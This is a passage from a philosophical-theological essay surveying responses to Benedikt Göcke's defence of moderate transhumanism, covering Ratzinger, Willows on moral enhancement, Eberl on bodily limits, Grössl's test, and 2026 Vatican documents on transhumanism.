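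Mørch's criticism of Kurzweil gives Göcke some support. Mørch objects that Kurzweil makes the future depend entirely on conditions that already exist, whereas Christians believe that God intervenes in history and brings about something really new. If the resurrection is new in this sense, a long life can neither produce nor prevent it, which is what Göcke's argument requires. Mørch can consistently hold that God both transforms the old creation and adds something new to it. But then he too needs some distinction between creation and eschatology, so his complaint must be that Göcke separates them too sharply.

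Mørch's objection also has some force if we think of hope as something people do, because Göcke's argument protects the content of the hope but can't guarantee that anyone will go on hoping. By Bjork's figures, medicine and other advances have lengthened average lives by more than 60% in about a century. The creeds still promise the same resurrection, but people may think about it less when death seems far away. A cyborg who expects to live another thousand years could easily put off the question of God and die in an accident before she considers it.

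This worry is greater for the deathless cyborg than for ordinary enhancements. Few people would look for salvation in a drug that improved their memory. But freedom from ageing and disease is among the main things transhumanists promise, so it is harder to accept the technology without also looking to it for salvation. A woman could still want the extra centuries to look after her children, finish her work and help her neighbours, without supposing that they would save her.

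## How have other philosophers and theologians responded?

Few scholars have responded directly to Göcke's article, most of them long after it was published. *Transhumanism and Christianity* (2020), the earliest extended critique, appeared in *Religion & Theology*. Peters adopted much of the proposal in 2024, a Spanish typology of transhumanism used Göcke's distinctions in 2025, and Mørch published his objection about salvation in 2026. Several other Christian writers have discussed where enhancement should stop but do not reply to Göcke. Their answers are useful for testing his but are not evidence of his influence.

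### The critique from Joseph Ratzinger's thought

*Transhumanism and Christianity* takes the standpoint of Joseph Ratzinger, the German theologian who was Pope Benedict XVI from 2005 to 2013, to examine the claim that Christians should endorse moderate enhancement. The essay critically analyzes Göcke's main arguments, then discusses the idea of freedom behind such proposals, and finally compares the posthuman with Jesus Christ.

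Ratzinger thought modern people tend to understand freedom as doing whatever they want without depending on anyone. In his essay "Truth and Freedom" (1996), he replied that nobody lives like that. We come from other people, live with them and are responsible for them, most obviously when a mother carries a child. Someone who sees dependence as a defect will probably see the body as a defect too, since it needs food, sleep and eventually nursing care. This view leads easily to the technological "new man", which the 2020 essay treats as the picture of humanity that this concept of freedom implies.

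As pope, Ratzinger applied a similar thought to technology. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a Vatican study of what it means to be human, quotes his warning against a person's claim to be "solely responsible for producing what he or she becomes". According to the same study, however, he also believed technological progress answers a vocation from God.

The critique of freedom applies most strongly to people who defend morphological freedom, and Göcke's objective scale already separates him from them. His autonomy condition protects people's ability to choose, but it doesn't make their choices right. His view is more vulnerable to the critique's point about dependence. A man whose memory, stamina and health became so good that he never needed help might lose patience with everyone who does. Each of his capacities would have improved, yet Ratzinger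 would say that he had become less free. Göcke could reply that communion with God and other people is part of the human vocation, which his own tests already include. The objective scale would then have to give a lot of weight to whatever helps people live together, which his definition doesn't mention.

The comparison with Christ relies on what the essay calls Ratzinger's "theo-evolutionary" image of Jesus as the "man of the future". In *Introduction to Christianity* (1968), Ratzinger drew on the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who believed that evolution was moving towards Christ. Ratzinger described Jesus as the man in whom the next leap of evolution had already happened. The leap took him out of the isolation of a separate self and into complete openness to God and others, but did not make him stronger or cleverer than other people. On this view, transhumanists are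 wrong to look for the future human being in enhanced abilities.

Göcke can accept almost all of this, since a person can take a memory drug without regarding herself as the next stage of humanity. The comparison may also help him, because his view of the image of God gave him no reason to prefer moderate enhancement to radical enhancement. Ratzinger's account of Christ suggests one, which is that taking us beyond human nature is God's work. I would not rely much on this reason against every qualitative change, however, since a diver who wanted gills would hardly be seeking what the resurrection offers.

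A more awkward problem for the objective scale is that Christians regard Jesus as the perfect human being, yet a list of physical and mental capacities does not capture what they admire in him. He died young, in pain and without using his power to save himself. Göcke can reply that the scale is meant to measure abilities, not holiness. That seems right, but then a person could rise a long way on the scale without becoming better in the sense that matters most to a Christian.

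### Can technology make people good?

Adam Willows's *Supplementing Virtue* (2017), published three months before Göcke's article, considers moral enhancement, the use of technology to give people morally better motives. An opponent of enhancement can always say that a sharper memory might be bad for the person who has it, but it is much harder to say this about being good. Thomas Aquinas held that nobody can be truly happy without a rightly ordered will, so virtue is part of a good life as well as a means to it. Willows concludes that theological virtue ethicists must support the pursuit of moral enhancement if it really makes people morally better. His argument gives Christians a specifically Christian reason to support it, whereas Göcke argues from moral assumptions that an atheist could share.

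Some drugs already affect moral behaviour. In one experiment that Willows cites, the antidepressant citalopram made people less willing to harm others, in imagined cases and in a real exchange of money. Other studies found that oxytocin increased trust and that paroxetine, another antidepressant, reduced hostility. But Willows denies that such changes make people virtuous, because a virtuous person also needs prudence, the practical wisdom to see what a situation requires.

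Willows gives the example of Jane, who has become more empathetic after taking psilocybin. She praises a shy employee so warmly in a meeting that he is embarrassed and his colleagues are jealous. At home she knows that her daughter needs a stern word, but she can't bear to make her cry, and the girl's behaviour gets worse. Jane's motives have improved without any improvement in her judgement, which Willows thinks people acquire through experience. He therefore proposes a more modest aim he calls "moral supplementation". A drug might remove an obstacle to moral growth, such as an addiction or a very poor memory, but it can't guarantee growth and may sometimes do harm.

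This is convincing about the drugs he discusses, but I am less sure that it sets a permanent limit. Willows compares moral enhancement with the virtues that Aquinas thought God infuses directly, to show that people might acquire virtue without practice. But Aquinas thought God infuses prudence as well, so the comparison suggests that prudence need not always come slowly. A better memory might also help people learn more from the experience they have.

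Willows adds to Göcke's condition about autonomy by arguing that an implant that made unkindness impossible would not even make its bearer kind, since kindness includes knowing when to speak and when to keep quiet. He is also more relaxed than many Christians about the line between therapy and enhancement, and asks why we should allow caffeine but not modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake. He sees limits to what technology can achieve, but leaves Christians fairly free to try it.

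### Where does the body set a limit?

Jason Eberl takes a stricter view in *Enhancing the Imago Dei*, where he argues mainly against "substrate independence", the idea that a mind could exist in something other than a living body, so that engineers could upload it to a computer. He accepts moderate enhancements that help us flourish as "living, sentient, social, and rational animals". This is close to Göcke's position, but Eberl's abstract does not mention Göcke, and the similarity does not show that Eberl drew on his work.

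The two tests can give different results. Suppose a drug let a student concentrate for twenty hours a day but removed any wish for company. Göcke's distinction between quantitative and qualitative enhancement would not exclude the drug, because humans can already concentrate. Eberl's test would, because the drug makes the student worse off as a social animal. Göcke could get the same result if his scale measured a whole life, and Eberl's phrase describes well what the scale should measure.

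*Why Christians Should Not Embrace Extreme Transhumanism* is about people who hope to keep their minds going without any organic parts. Its abstract does not mention Göcke either. The paper appeared in August 2025 in an issue of *Christian Bioethics* whose introduction, *Christianity, Technology, and Culture in the Age of the Posthuman* (2025), discusses how far transhumanism can be reconciled with a Christian worldview. The paper's metaphysical argument is that no animal can become inorganic. The only reply this leaves transhumanists is that a person is distinct from the animal, much as a statue is arguably distinct from its bronze, and could therefore survive in new material.

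The paper argues on moral grounds that even if the person survived, the animal would die, and the surgeons would have killed it. They might appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits an act with a bad effect that the agent foresees but does not intend. For example, a doctor may give a dying patient morphine for pain, knowing that it could shorten her life. According to the paper, this defence fails because nobody can intend to rebuild a person in this way without also intending to take the animal apart.

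That seems right if surgeons remove healthy organs to make room for machines. It is less clear if a patient's organs fail one after another and surgeons replace only those that have already stopped working. The charge of killing would then be much weaker, because disease would have destroyed the animal, but the metaphysical argument would remain. There may be no exact point at which the replacements become fatal, but a man can be bald even though no exact number of lost hairs makes him so.

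The paper's theological argument is that the animal's death would also end the person's life processes and begin the state that God has ordained between death and resurrection. A procedure meant to avoid death would therefore cause it. This unexpectedly protects Göcke's claim about Christian hope, since a believer who became wholly inorganic would already have died and would be awaiting the resurrection like any other dead Christian.

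### Has Göcke changed his mind?

Göcke wrote about the subject again in 2018, in a long philosophical essay in *Designobjekt Mensch*. In Göcke and Meier-Hamidi's summary, he concludes that the objections to moderate transhumanism are not fully convincing, and that there are good reasons for it at least within a utilitarian ethics of well-being. Utilitarians judge actions by how much good they produce overall. That ethics is more specific than the "plausible moral assumptions" of the 2017 abstract, but it is a difficult basis for a Catholic, because the church rejects the view that good results alone can justify an act. The phrase "at least" leaves room for other moral grounds. Christians who are not utilitarians also care about well-being, but they will want to know what else an enhancement involves.

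In the same volume, Johannes Grössl proposes a theological test. He holds that human beings are essentially moral subjects, made for relationships with others and able to think of God and accept his revelation in faith. Transhumanism is theologically acceptable, on his view, only if it leaves all of this unchanged. A person with gills could pass this test, although Göcke would count gills as a qualitative change, but a pill that improved concentration by destroying the capacity for faith would fail. Grössl protects what Christians have most reason to protect, and his test seems to explain better than Göcke's why some changes would be worse than others.

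Grössl also thinks that Christian anthropology is mainly about forming a character in this life that matters for the next. If Göcke adopted this view, he would have a reply to Mørch's charge that he separates creation from the last things. He could say that enhancement might affect the kind of person God saves, even though it could not save anyone.

Another contributor, Katharina Klöcker, rejects the kind of natural law ethics that derives commands and prohibitions from human nature. She describes human beings as autonomous co-creators of themselves, which would help Göcke against his natural law critics. But she thinks autonomy includes accepting the chance events of one's life and making them one's own. People who tried to remove chance altogether might end up as biological puppets. Göcke's condition about free agency should rule out that result, but it doesn't specify how much chance a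 free life needs.

Göcke and Grössl (2021) introduce a journal issue on digital technology in *Anthropologie der Digitalisierung*. They distinguish transhumanism, which seeks to improve humans by genetic and cybernetic means, from technological posthumanism, which wants to replace biological existence with a virtual one. Mind uploading, which the earlier vocabulary would have called radical transhumanism, now falls under posthumanism. They leave open whether human nature has any normative status and whether people may improve their own essence. They also ask whether technology might hold the key to human redemption, a question that would seem odd to anyone who thinks transhumanist aims are irrelevant to faith.

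Editors introducing a collection usually leave questions for their contributors to answer, so these are not evidence that Göcke has retreated from his position. Göcke and Grössl cite "Christian Cyborgs" without correcting it, and they call for nuanced positions between technological utopias and dystopias, which is where moderate transhumanism is supposed to stand. Göcke also became editor of Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Transhumanism and Theology Bookseries*, which invites work from any religious tradition on both the prospects and the problems of transhumanism. He seems to have kept his conclusion while taking more interest in the arguments around it.

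### Recent Catholic documents

Göcke's claim that nothing in Christian faith contradicts the transhumanist agenda must now be tested against two Vatican texts from 2026. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, released on 25 May, has the greater authority. Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, "Magnifica Humanitas"* (2026) describes the encyclical's theme as preserving human virtues during rapid technological change, especially in artificial intelligence. That concern is compatible with a memory drug, provided people do not come to rely on the drug instead of the virtues.

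*Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* discusses transhumanism at length. The International Theological Commission, whose theologians advise the Vatican's doctrinal office, approved it unanimously in 2025, and Leo XIV approved its publication in February 2026. The commission counts redesigning human beings as part of transhumanism, and says transhumanists want to overcome limits including ageing and even death. It calls the search for immortality within this world "a presumption that is both naive and arrogant". If "the transhumanist agenda" in Göcke's abstract meant this movement, the commission would flatly disagree with him.

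The disagreement is much smaller if Göcke meant the moderate agenda. The International Theological Commission says that the desire to surpass oneself belongs to human nature. It objects when surpassing means the "replacement or suppression of the human", and says the right way to surpass oneself is through union with God by grace, for which Dante coined the word *transumanar*. A quantitative enhancement need not replace anything human. The deathless cyborg is harder to defend, because the commission lists the conquest of ageing first among the ambitions it criticises. Göcke could reply that his cyborg doesn't expect technology to give her what only God can, but she would still have to show that she has a better reason for wanting a longer life than refusing to accept that she is finite.

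The commission also criticises transhumanists for focusing on individuals and trusting science to improve their well-being, while markets leave poorer people with few real choices. It wants Christians to look at history from the perspective of its victims and asks what the weak lose through progress. This criticism applies even to the moderate agenda, as the case of the expensive memory treatment showed, and Göcke can answer it only for enhancements that poor people can also get.
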